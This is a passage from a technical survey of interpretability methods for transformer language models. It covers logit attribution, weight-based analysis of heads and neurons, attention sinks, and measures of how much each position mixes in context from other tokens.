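$$\mathrm{DLA}_w(c) = W_U[w] \cdot o^c$$

where $W_U[w]$ is the unembedding vector of $w$. The 12-layer attention-only model then has 145 terms, one for each head and one for the embedding. Each head's term combines every path that ends with that head, however long. MLPs fit in as well, since the method uses only their outputs, and so do single neurons.

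An attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so one can split its attribution further by source. The share of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ that comes from position $j$ is

$$A_{nj}^{\ell,h}\; W_U[w] \cdot W_{OV}^{\ell,h}\, x_j^{\ell-1}$$

with $n$ for the final position. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this version to study how models recall facts. In the two-token example, the head's attribution is 1.7, of which 1.6 comes from A and 0.1 from B.

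A single logit has no absolute meaning, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component that raised every logit by 5 would look important for every token but have no effect on the prediction. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also define the attribution for the difference between two logits, where any shift common to both cancels.

Papers handle normalisation differently. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ignores it when splitting logits by layer, head and source position. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats the final normalisation as if it left each contribution unchanged, and offers a variant that addresses the bias this causes in the scores of early-layer heads.

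*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) holds the final scale fixed, as in the derivation above. In one example, its attributions sum to within 0.04 logits of the true margin of 4.31.

A total that close confirms that the terms add up correctly, but individual terms can still mislead. In the same example, the final layer's attribution is only 0.7, although learned features related to verifying and checking contribute 3.5 logits to it. Other features in that layer offset most of this contribution. Components can also cancel each other's outputs. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution memory* examines outputs that later components remove from the stream.

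Splitting by source position also doesn't separate token-level from contextual information in a deep model. In a first-layer head, $x_j^0$ is the embedding of the token at $j$, so its share of the logit comes from that token. In layer 10, $x_j^9$ also contains information that nine layers of attention moved to $j$ from other positions, so an attribution of 1.6 to the word "bank" may come more from "steep" than from "bank".

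## What can be read from the weights alone

Unlike the attention patterns in a path expansion, the weight matrices are the same for every text, so researchers can multiply them together without running the model. In the first layer, where the input is still the embedding, the products are tables indexed by tokens.

### Tables over tokens

A neuron in the first MLP with input weights $w$ has one table for the current token, $w W_E$, and one table per attention head $h$ for the tokens that head attends to, $w W_{OV}^h W_E$. Each entry measures how strongly a token pushes the neuron towards activating. Elhage and colleagues compare these tables to the weights of an image-recognition network, where a neuron has one set of weights for each relative position instead of each head. A neuron for riverbanks could have a large entry for "bank" in its current-token table and another for "steep" in one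 head's table.

For a first-layer head, the table is the matrix $C^h = W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ from the path expansion. Some of its entries reflect quirks of the tokenizer. The name "Ralph" is often a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads in the one-layer models attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

A small entry doesn't prove that the model ignores a token, since another head may do the same job. Attention scores from different current tokens aren't directly comparable, because the softmax normalizes scores separately at each position.

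### Copying scores

With 2.5 billion entries per head, the tables need a summary. Elhage and colleagues wanted one for copying, where attending to a token raises that token's own score. They used the eigenvalues of $C^h$, the numbers $\lambda$ for which some vector $v$ satisfies

$$C^h v = \lambda v$$

Here $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the scores of the same combination. The combination might be all plural words, or one word with its different capitalisations. A common summary is $\sum_k \lambda_k / \sum_k |\lambda_k|$, which is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and near 0 for a random matrix, which has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. The calculation takes little compute because a head that works in 64 dimensions has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and the 64 × 64 matrix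 $W_V W_E W_U W_O$ has the same ones.

By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copy to a significant degree, which agrees with what Elhage and colleagues found by inspecting the tables by hand. In the two-layer model, the induction heads scored near the maximum both for copying and for matching the current token against the token before each earlier position.

Positive eigenvalues are still not proof of copying. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

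$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

where each column shows what attending to one token does to the two scores. The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the copying score is a perfect 1. Yet attending to the first token lowers its own score by 1. This can happen when the eigenvectors aren't at right angles to each other. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here $-1 + 5 = 4$, so they only establish that the head copies on average. One can look at the diagonal directly, or count how often a token raises itself more than any other token, but Elhage and colleagues don't consider any of these measures fully reliable. In slightly larger models they also found heads that copy gender, number or tense from nearby words, which is copying of a kind but not of individual tokens.

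### How the first layer finds the pieces of a word

The weights of the first layer also show where its heads tend to attend. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used this to study detokenization, the joining of word pieces into representations of whole words, in one model, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Earlier evidence for detokenization came from probes and interventions on chosen inputs.

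GPT-2's input at position $i$ is a token embedding $e_i$ plus a learned position vector $p_i$. Normalisation then divides the sum by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and the rest of the normalisation folds into the weights. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$, before scaling, becomes a sum of six terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK} p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

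The vector $b$ comes from the query bias. The key bias cancels in the softmax because it adds the same amount to every score.

Apart from the scaling, the first term depends only on the pair of tokens. When the current token is "iens", head 7 (counting from 0) ranks "sap" highest of all 50,257 vocabulary entries, as in "sapiens", followed by "Al", as in "Aliens". For "tarian", head 4 ranks "Liber" first. For "Jackson", head 7 ranks "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" highest, so the heads pick out names as well as words split across tokens.

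Kamoda and colleagues then used AUC (where 0.5 is chance) to compare this ranking with how often each token pair occurs in a corpus of web text.

| First-layer head | AUC for frequent pairs |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.29 |

Head 1 does badly because it gives its highest scores to another copy of the current token, which doesn't help join "sap" to "iens".

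A matching token far away isn't part of the same word, so detokenization also needs a preference for nearby tokens, which the position terms supply. The term $b^\top p_j / \sigma_j$ rises almost steadily towards the current position. The term with two position vectors oscillates but is also high for nearby tokens. After the softmax, their sum puts nearly all the weight on the last few tokens. On real text, head 7's average attention at position 500 closely followed this prediction. The prediction failed for head 1, because its token-pair scores range from −47 to 127 and outweigh the position scores, which span only about 40.

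Of the other three terms, $b^\top e_j / \sigma_j$ matters most, while the two that mix token and position matter little. In head 7 it favours rare tokens (its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68), which tend to be more informative. Normalisation also matters at the start of the text, where $\sigma_j$ is exceptionally large. Before division, the score there is negative, so dividing it by a large number brings it closer to zero and can lift it above the other scores. The first token then attracts attention, at least in short texts.

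This is strong evidence about where some first-layer heads attend in one small model. It doesn't explain how the model combines the pieces, though experiments on split words suggest that an MLP does most of this. It also doesn't explain how the model avoids joining tokens that don't need to be joined. For example, "bank" is already a whole word, but the position terms still favour the token before it. Kamoda and colleagues leave open where the model switches the mechanism off. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have neither learned position vectors nor these biases, so the six-term split doesn't apply to them.

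### The first MLP as an extended embedding

Several studies of GPT-2 small found that later components get the identity of the token at a position more from the first MLP's output than from the embedding. This may be because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The direct path is then $W_E^\top W_E$, which is symmetric. It must therefore add the same amount to the logit for "Obama" after "Barack" as to the logit for "Barack" after "Obama", a symmetry that the first MLP can break.

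In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) replace $W_E$ in their token tables with an "effective embedding", $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$. This is the first MLP's output for each token with attention removed, so it depends on the token alone. To justify the replacement, they subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output. The average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

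So later layers can do without the original embedding. But the MLP in that experiment still received whatever first-layer attention had added, so the result doesn't show that the MLP's output depends only on the token.

A better test is whether tables built from the effective embedding predict what a later head does. McDougall and colleagues tried this on head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of a second "love". So its table should have a strongly negative diagonal, and it does. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten that the head lowers most. In web text, the figure was 78.2% when the head attended strongly to a token. The tables are therefore good predictors of what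 this head writes, even though ten layers come before it.

The effective embedding works less well for predicting where the head attends. McDougall and colleagues took the tokens that mattered most to the head in real text and kept only the part of the head's key input that lay along the effective embedding. Attention to those tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. When they replaced the effective embedding with the vector that each token produces at layer 10 when it can attend only to itself and the opening marker, the median fall was 0.06. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from losing token-level information that later layers add, and some of the rest presumably comes from losing context.

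The detokenization heads are another exception. Attention in the first layer can add information about "sap" to the "iens" position before the MLP in that layer processes it. First-layer neurons that track the topic of a passage depend on even more of the text. The extended embedding therefore probably describes whole words better than word pieces.

### Neurons and heads that erase

Elhage and colleagues saw two hints in the weights that some neurons and attention heads erase information from the residual stream. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights. If such a neuron reads 3 units along a direction and writes −3 units back, the two cancel. Some heads attend mostly to their own position and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_O W_V$, which would have the same effect.

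*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that almost all of the most frequently active neurons in GPT-2 models have nearly opposite input and output weights. However, the cosine between the two rarely goes beyond ±0.8, so a neuron would rarely erase exactly what it reads.

Newer models use gated neurons, which read two directions and multiply the results:

$$\text{activation} = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

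Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares $w_{\text{in}}$ with the output weights in 12 models with gated neurons, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In every model, the median cosine similarity was positive in the early-middle layers, where neurons tend to strengthen what they detect, and negative in the last layers, where they tend to erase it. In GPT-2, the neurons that erase what they detect are mostly in earlier layers, so findings about them may not carry over to current models.

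Weights can also suggest the wrong role for a neuron. From its weights, one neuron in OLMo-7B appears to remove the prediction "again". But after a word like "once", where "again" is only weakly predicted, the gate takes a small negative value and the neuron strengthens that prediction instead.

Confirming erasure requires running the model. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, confirmed it in a four-layer model, where six of the eight heads in layer 2 together removed about 91% of what one layer-0 head had written. When they kept the layer-0 head's output out of the value inputs of those six heads, 91% of it was still in the residual stream after layer 2's attention, compared with 12% normally.

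Direct logit attribution did not detect this erasure. On "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it credited the layer-0 head with favouring "bottom" over "top". The credit hardly changed when the head's input came from unrelated text, so the head wasn't using the sentence. The later heads may be erasing something closer to a constant than to information about any token. This result comes from one head in one small model, and it is not yet known how common such erasure is.

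### Beyond the first layer

From the second layer on, a table built from $W_E$ covers only part of a component's input. One can still compute the virtual weights between two components, but they describe only a possible connection. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the contribution of one transcoder unit to a later one as

$$a \,(d \cdot f)$$

where $a$ is the earlier unit's activation, $d$ its output direction and $f$ the later unit's input direction. The weights fix $d \cdot f$, but $a$ depends on the text. If $a$ is zero whenever the later unit is active, even a very large $d \cdot f$ contributes nothing to it.

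The method therefore uses the weights only to propose tokens for each unit, then runs the model and keeps the tokens that activate the unit. At least one token remained for 58.8% of units in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was highest in the early layers, fell in the middle and partly recovered in the later layers, where some units map a token to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for". A unit with no remaining token isn't necessarily contextual, since the method may not have proposed the right token.

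Another approach interprets weights from any layer by projecting them onto the vocabulary. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended it from MLP output weights to every weight matrix, mainly in GPT-2 medium. They left out normalisation and biases and assumed that the residual stream can be read as tokens at every depth. As partial support, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the sentiment of film reviews and projected the changes in its weights onto the vocabulary, which gave words of praise and criticism.

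Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested the idea on heads in six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. For relations such as country to capital, they counted how often a head's table ranked the right answer near the top. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between these scores and what the heads wrote on real prompts was 0.85 for capitals, whether or not the head could attend to the rest of the prompt. For a word's last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt. Removing the heads with the highest scores for capitals reduced accuracy on capital questions from 97% to zero, while removing random heads reduced it only to 95%.

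Single neurons are harder to interpret because one neuron's weights often mix several concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, rotate a neuron's weight vector until it affects a few tokens strongly and most others hardly at all, then hide those tokens and repeat. To check the directions this produces, they had a language model describe each one and write texts that matched the description. For 46–71% of the directions, the matching texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did, compared with 33–49% for directions from learned dictionaries. The rotation uses no data, but the descriptions also drew on texts that had activated each direction, so the test doesn't rely on weights alone.

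Even a correct reading of a component's weights in vocabulary terms doesn't show whether the component is token-level. A neuron whose output weights promote "river", "shore" and "mud" could be responding to the token "bank" or to a paragraph about fishing.

Training a model to have readable weights may be easier than reading the weights of an ordinary dense model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) then proposed a short explanation of when each remaining weight should be active and checked it on new data. Counting the zeros, which are trivial to explain, the explanations that passed covered a large fraction of the weights in sparse models but not in ordinary dense models.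 However, the sparse models are less capable for their size, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

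## Measuring how much each component mixes in from other tokens

The weight matrices show what a head would copy from a token if it attended to it. How much the head actually copies depends on the text, so researchers have to run the model and measure it. Attention weights add up to one at each position, but they match each token's share of the head's output only if the value vectors are about equally long. For example, if a head at "was" gives "bank" a weight of 0.8, about 80% of what the head adds comes from "bank" only under that condition. In many large models, the first token's value vector differs greatly in length from the others.

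### Heads that rest on the first token

Many heads attend mostly to the first token, which is often just a start-of-text marker. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, counted the heads that give this token an average weight of at least 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, these made up 85–100% of heads once the pattern had set in. The softmax forces each head's weights to add up to one, so a head still has to attend somewhere when no token is relevant.

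The first token suits this purpose because a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SinkRouter*, found that its value vector stays close to zero in every layer, while those of other tokens are much longer. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of at least $1-\delta$, the value vector there has length at most $\varepsilon$, and no other value vector is longer than $V$. Then the head's weighted sum $u$ satisfies

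$$\lVert u \rVert \le \varepsilon + \delta V$$

If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8, its output can be at most about a fifth as long as the longest ordinary value vector. The real output is probably much smaller, because the remaining weight is spread thinly over the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, with texts of about 8,000 tokens, heads that gave the first token a weight of 0.80 gave no other token more than 0.018 on average.

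Liu and colleagues used this to speed up text generation. Their method predicts which groups of heads will attend mostly to the first token and fills in zeros for their output instead of computing it. With a context of 512,000 tokens, generation was up to 2.03 times as fast, and accuracy on long-text benchmarks stayed competitive. An attention map would have shown the first token as the main source for these heads.

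Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the pattern to the residual stream, where the first token's vector grows to at least a hundred times the length of the others. Normalisation rescales this vector before a head reads it, so its value vector can still be tiny. When they removed what the first layer's MLP adds at the first token in Llama 3 8B, the vector stayed within twice the length of the others, and no head used the first token as an attention sink.

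They also propose that models mix information broadly in roughly the first fifth of their layers, mix very little in the middle, and attend locally in the last 15%. The near-zero value vectors support the claim about the middle layers. The evidence for broad mixing in the early layers is weaker because it is based on how evenly the attention weights spread over the text, and a head can attend evenly to a hundred tokens whose values mostly cancel, adding little information.

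### From attention weights to vector lengths

A better measure uses the vectors that attention actually adds. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the output of an attention block at position $i$ into what comes from other positions, $c_i$, and what the block keeps from the present one, $k_i$:

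$$c_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \ne i} A^h_{ij}\, W_{OV}^h x_j, \qquad k_i = x_i + \sum_h A^h_{ii}\, W_{OV}^h x_i$$

The context-mixing ratio compares their lengths:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert k_i \rVert}$$

To include normalisation, they freeze its scale as in the path sum and apply the normalisation to both vectors before measuring them. The scale then cancels, so only mean subtraction and the learned weights for each coordinate affect the ratio.

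They applied this measure to BERT and its successor RoBERTa. BERT is a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words and attends to the text on both sides of a position. The table shows how the average share from other tokens on Wikipedia text changes as the measure includes more of the attention block.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
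| Lengths of the vectors that attention adds | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| These lengths and the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same with normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Most of the drop comes from the residual connection, which carries a much longer vector than the one the heads add. In BERT-base, the final ratio ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% across individual tokens and layers. The average ratio is higher in models with fewer layers, at 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large, presumably because more of the mixing has to happen in each layer.

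These models are older and were trained on an unusual task. Most of the words BERT receives are visible and correct, and its training rewards it for reproducing them, so keeping the current token is a sensible default. At masked positions, where there is no word to keep, BERT mixes in relatively more context in the middle and later layers. A model like GPT-2 always predicts the token at a different position, so its mixing ratios could well be higher.

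Nor does a ratio of 18.8% mean that BERT's final vectors are about four fifths token-level. The vector that layer 8 keeps already includes what seven earlier layers brought in from other tokens. As a rough calculation, if each of 12 layers kept 81.2% and nothing flowed back from other positions, the original token's share at the end would be

$$0.812^{12} \approx 0.08$$

Small amounts of mixing add up, but more slowly than attention maps suggest. This is consistent with the finding that a classifier can still recover the input token from BERT's later vectors.

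### A large contribution can be useless

In the two-token example, the head brings $(1.6, 0)$ from A, and the stream keeps $(0, 1.1)$ from B. The context-mixing ratio at B is therefore

$$\frac{1.6}{1.6 + 1.1} \approx 0.59$$

By this measure, more than half of the vector is contextual. But for a next token whose output direction is $(0, 1)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, the logit is 1.1, and all of it comes from B. The context supplies the longer vector, but that vector adds nothing to this logit because it is orthogonal to the output direction.

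With normalisation, the context does affect the logit, but the direct contribution doesn't show this effect. After RMSNorm, this token's logit is 0.80 with A in the text and 1.41 without it. A lowers the logit only by making the vector longer.

Conversely, a short vector from one context token may lie exactly along the direction that a later neuron reads and determine whether that neuron activates. Vector lengths measure how much a component mixes in from other tokens, but a different test is needed to show whether later components use it.

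### What rollout, ALTI and value zeroing assume

Attention rollout is older than the context-mixing ratio and tries to cover the whole model at once. It gives the residual connection and the attention heads equal weight in every layer and multiplies the resulting matrices:

$$R = \hat{A}^L \hat{A}^{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}^1, \qquad \hat{A}^\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} A^\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Each row of $R$ is then meant to give every input token's share of one final vector. The measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues undermine the equal weights, which would have other tokens supply 48.6% in an average BERT layer instead of 18.8%. This error compounds over 12 layers, so by the same rough calculation as before, the original token would keep 0.03% of its vector instead of 8%.

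A second method, ALTI, keeps the measured vectors but doesn't go by their length. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà give two reasons. Vectors from different tokens point in different directions, which a length ignores, and a few coordinates with huge values can dominate it. They instead measure how close each token's vector $T_j$ is to the block's full output $y$. The score is

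$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j \rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute coordinates. Dividing by the total turns the scores into shares, which ALTI then multiplies across layers as rollout does. On four tasks with BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, deleting the tokens that ALTI ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than deleting those chosen by gradient methods.

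ALTI does not detect erasure. If the stream holds $(3, 0)$ and the context adds $(-1, 0)$, the output is $(2, 0)$. The context vector is 3 away from the output, more than the output's own length of 2, so it gets a score of 0 even though it removed a third of the original vector. The context-mixing ratio would be 0.25. This could matter because many neurons and heads seem to write the negative of what they read.

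Both methods stop at the attention block. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that the MLP can then change the vectors so much that mixing has to be measured at the end of the layer. Its method, value zeroing, sets one token's value vectors to zero in all heads when computing the output at position $i$, but leaves the attention weights unchanged. The score is the cosine distance between the new and original vectors at $i$ after the MLP.

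The paper tested this on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with "do" masked, the model needs "pictures" to choose between "do" and "does". BERT chose correctly in 96% of such cases. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores at identifying the deciding word, and the norm-based method with the residual connection suggested that BERT hardly used it. Value zeroing identified it more clearly than the other methods.

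Part of this difference follows from the definitions. The norm-based score includes the vector that the masked position keeps from itself, so "pictures" gets only a small share. Value zeroing never removes that vector, so the deciding word is compared only with what attention brings in. This makes value zeroing suitable for ranking context tokens, but not for measuring how much of a vector comes from context.

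The two-token example shows how far the methods can disagree. These are the shares they give to A, leaving out normalisation:

| Method | Share from A |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.40 |
| Context-mixing ratio | 0.59 |
| ALTI | 0.59 |
| Attention weight | 0.80 |
| Lengths of the attended vectors only | 0.94 |
| Value zeroing | over 0.99 |

Each figure is correct by its own definition, so a statement like "this layer is 60% contextual" means little without the method used to measure it.

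### Following each token through every layer

Rollout and ALTI multiply shares, which loses the directions of the vectors. One can instead carry the vectors themselves through the network. At the start, each position holds only its own embedding. Attention then copies each token's part to other positions. If the attention weights and normalisation are frozen, the parts always add up to the actual residual stream. At the last layer, each logit is a sum with one term per input token.

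The difficulty is again the MLP, where each method has to adopt its own rule for dividing the output.

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) replaces each neuron's nonlinear function with its tangent line at the actual input. A neuron with input $u$ then has output $su + t$, where the slope $s$ and intercept $t$ are constant for this text. The method multiplies each token's part of $u$ by $s$ and collects the intercepts in a separate bias term. The token parts and the bias term add up exactly to the model's output. But the tangent poorly predicts what would happen if a token were missing, since the neuron's input might then fall on a different part of the curve.

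One way to rank tokens by influence is to subtract each token's term from the logits in turn and record how much the log probability of the next word falls. In a 125-million-parameter OPT model, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights, and most strongly in the first layer, where attention still operates on unmixed embeddings. The most influential tokens were mainly those that often occur together with the predicted word, followed by those linked to it grammatically or referring to the same thing. Much of what counts as contextual because it comes from other tokens may therefore be fairly simple word association.

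Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, divide the MLP differently. For each neuron, they compute how much each token's part adds to its input and put these amounts through a softmax. The results decide how to share out the neuron's output. If $a_m$ is the input from token $m$, the share is

$$\alpha_m = \frac{\exp(a_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(a_{m'})}$$

Suppose a ReLU neuron without a bias receives $-1$ from the present token and 3 from the context, so it outputs 2. The tangent method assigns $-1$ to the token and 3 to the context, while DePass assigns them 0.04 and 1.96. Both pairs sum to the correct output, but DePass gives the present token a positive share even though it lowered the neuron's input. Even a component that adds nothing to the input gets a nonzero share, because $\exp(0) = 1$.

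The resulting rankings are still useful. In one test, Hong and colleagues put false information in front of factual questions, which cut the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 57.5% to 10.2%. They then used a probe for untruthful content to choose which tokens to mask. An earlier method masks the tokens whose own vectors the probe scores as untruthful, and this brought accuracy back to 25.7%. DePass traces the probe's output back to the input tokens it came from, and masking those tokens brought accuracy to 43.1%.

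We would expect this gap if attention had spread the false content to positions whose own tokens were harmless. But the earlier method did better in both Qwen2 models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Tests of this kind also evaluate only how a method ranks tokens by importance. Many different divisions of the MLP's output would give a similar ranking, so the tests don't show whether the method divided it correctly.

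*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) tests whether contributions computed for parts of a layer are consistent with those computed for the whole layer. It uses integrated gradients, which moves the input in small steps from a baseline to its real value and adds up how much each token changes the output along the way. The paper applies this method to a whole layer of BERT-base, and separately to the attention part and the rest of the layer. If the separate contributions are meaningful, multiplying them and summing over heads should reproduce the contributions for the whole layer.

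How well this worked on 1,700 newspaper sentences depended on the baseline. When every token started from a copy of the target token's vector, the distance between the two sets of contributions was 0.214. When the whole-layer measurement started from zero vectors, the smallest distance was 0.769. Since each set adds up to one, moving just over half of the total contribution from one token to another would produce a distance of 0.77.

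Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances across baselines. This matters here because when the baseline is a copy of the target's vector, the target token never changes, so its contribution is zero by definition. When the researchers filled in an estimate for that contribution, the distance rose to 0.784. The good agreement therefore applies to how credit is divided among the other tokens, but the method has trouble dividing credit between the target token and its context. A likely cause is the residual connection, which the whole-layer measurement includes and the two-step route through the heads leaves out.

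The paper also plots the contributions for one sentence. In the first layer they come mostly from the token and its neighbours, in the middle layers from related phrases further away, and from about layer 9 on they spread over the whole sentence. This fits other findings about local context, but it is one example from one model.

### Sorting by component or by average

Another option is to give up on tracing tokens and sort the final vector by the kind of component that wrote each part. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, write BERT's vectors as a sum of four terms, for the input embedding, attention, the feed-forward layers and the biases. They measure a term $t$ by its dot product with the whole vector $e$:

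$$\mu(t) = \frac{e \cdot t}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

The four values always add up to 1, and a term that points against the total gets a negative value. This avoids some of the problems with measuring terms by their lengths.

On about 900,000 tokens of parliamentary debates, the input term started out dominant and fell to 0.045 at the last layer. The attention term did not average above 0.3 in any layer, while the feed-forward term was 0.4 or more in most layers. The biases, which depend on the token and context only through normalisation, made up as much as 23% of the output.

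The 4.5% and 30% shares do not measure token-level and contextual content, respectively. The attention term includes what heads copy from the current position to itself. More importantly, the largest term comes from the MLPs, whose output can depend on the token, the context or both. Mickus and colleagues tested whether a linear map could replace the MLPs, which would have let them trace that term further back, but the map left 30–60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

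Averages offer a different split. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, take the vectors for thousands of text sequences and write the one at position $t$ of sequence $c$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over sequence $c$ minus $\mu$. The $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ vectors cluster by topic. In GPT-2 they are nearly orthogonal to the $\mathrm{pos}_t$ vectors, with a mean cosine of about 0.05.

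Position makes up a large part of the residual stream in some models. With $\mu$ subtracted, the position part is 0.84 as large as the whole in GPT-2 on web text, by the paper's measure of size averaged over layers, but only 0.14 in Llama 2. Anyone who treats everything in GPT-2's stream that isn't the token as context will therefore count a good deal of position as context.

"Context" also has an unusual meaning in this split, because $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is one vector for the whole sequence and so includes later tokens that position $t$ can't attend to. The effect of "steep" on the next word, "bank", mostly ends up in the remainder, along with the identity of "bank" itself. The method therefore separates topic from position, but it doesn't separate a token from its local context.

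### Maps of how positions resemble each other

The most recent of these methods compares whole prompts. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, puts the vectors of all $T$ positions at one layer into a matrix, subtracts their mean to get $\tilde H$, and computes a token covariance map:

$$C = \frac{1}{D}\,\tilde H \tilde H^\top$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. Each entry shows how strongly the vectors at two positions vary together. Effective rank summarises the map in one number, roughly how many independent patterns it contains. It is close to 1 if a single pattern dominates and 4 if there are four equally strong ones.

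Eliasof computed these maps for 14 models from four families on 12 benchmarks, nearly all multiple-choice, for a total of 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. In 99.97% of them, the effective rank was lowest somewhere between the first and last layers sampled. It then rose, and the maps from late layers showed structure that followed the answer options. These results suggest that models first compress a prompt and then compare the answer options. At the low point, attention raised the effective rank by about 5% on average, and the MLP lowered it by about 7%.

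These maps don't measure mixing directly, because covariance is symmetric and doesn't show which token influenced the other. If "bank" occurs twice in a prompt, its two embeddings are identical, so they covary strongly even before any attention takes place.

The compression may also have a much duller explanation, namely the oversized vector at the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one very long vector forces a low-rank matrix. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the matrix of vectors satisfies

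$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the others line up with the first. Take 100 tokens, with a first vector of length 1,000 and the rest of length 1. Then $M$ is a million, $R$ is 99, and a single pattern holds at least 99.99% of the total, whatever the other 99 tokens contain.

Several facts fit this account. The low point stays at the same layer when the prompt or its answer options change, and the long vector also appears at a fixed layer in each model. Both are absent at the start of training and develop during it. In Llama 3 8B, removing the first MLP's output at the first token kept the entropy of the patterns at 0.4–0.5 bits, whereas it normally drops to 0.02 bits.

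Eliasof repeated the analysis with other normalisations, including one that subtracts the mean and then scales every vector to the same length, and still found a low point in 91% of cases. But this doesn't rule out the first token as the cause. In the example with 100 tokens, the long vector shifts the mean by 10 units, so subtracting the mean adds the same vector of length 10 to each of the other vectors, which have length 1. After scaling, they all point nearly the same way. Computing the maps without the first position would be a more convincing control.

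The structure in the late layers is harder to dismiss as unrelated to content. When Eliasof changed one answer option, the block of the map that changed most belonged to that option in 83% of 960 cases, compared with 31% by chance. The maps can locate where a prompt's content changed, even if the compression in the middle layers has little to do with content.

### Subtracting the embedding

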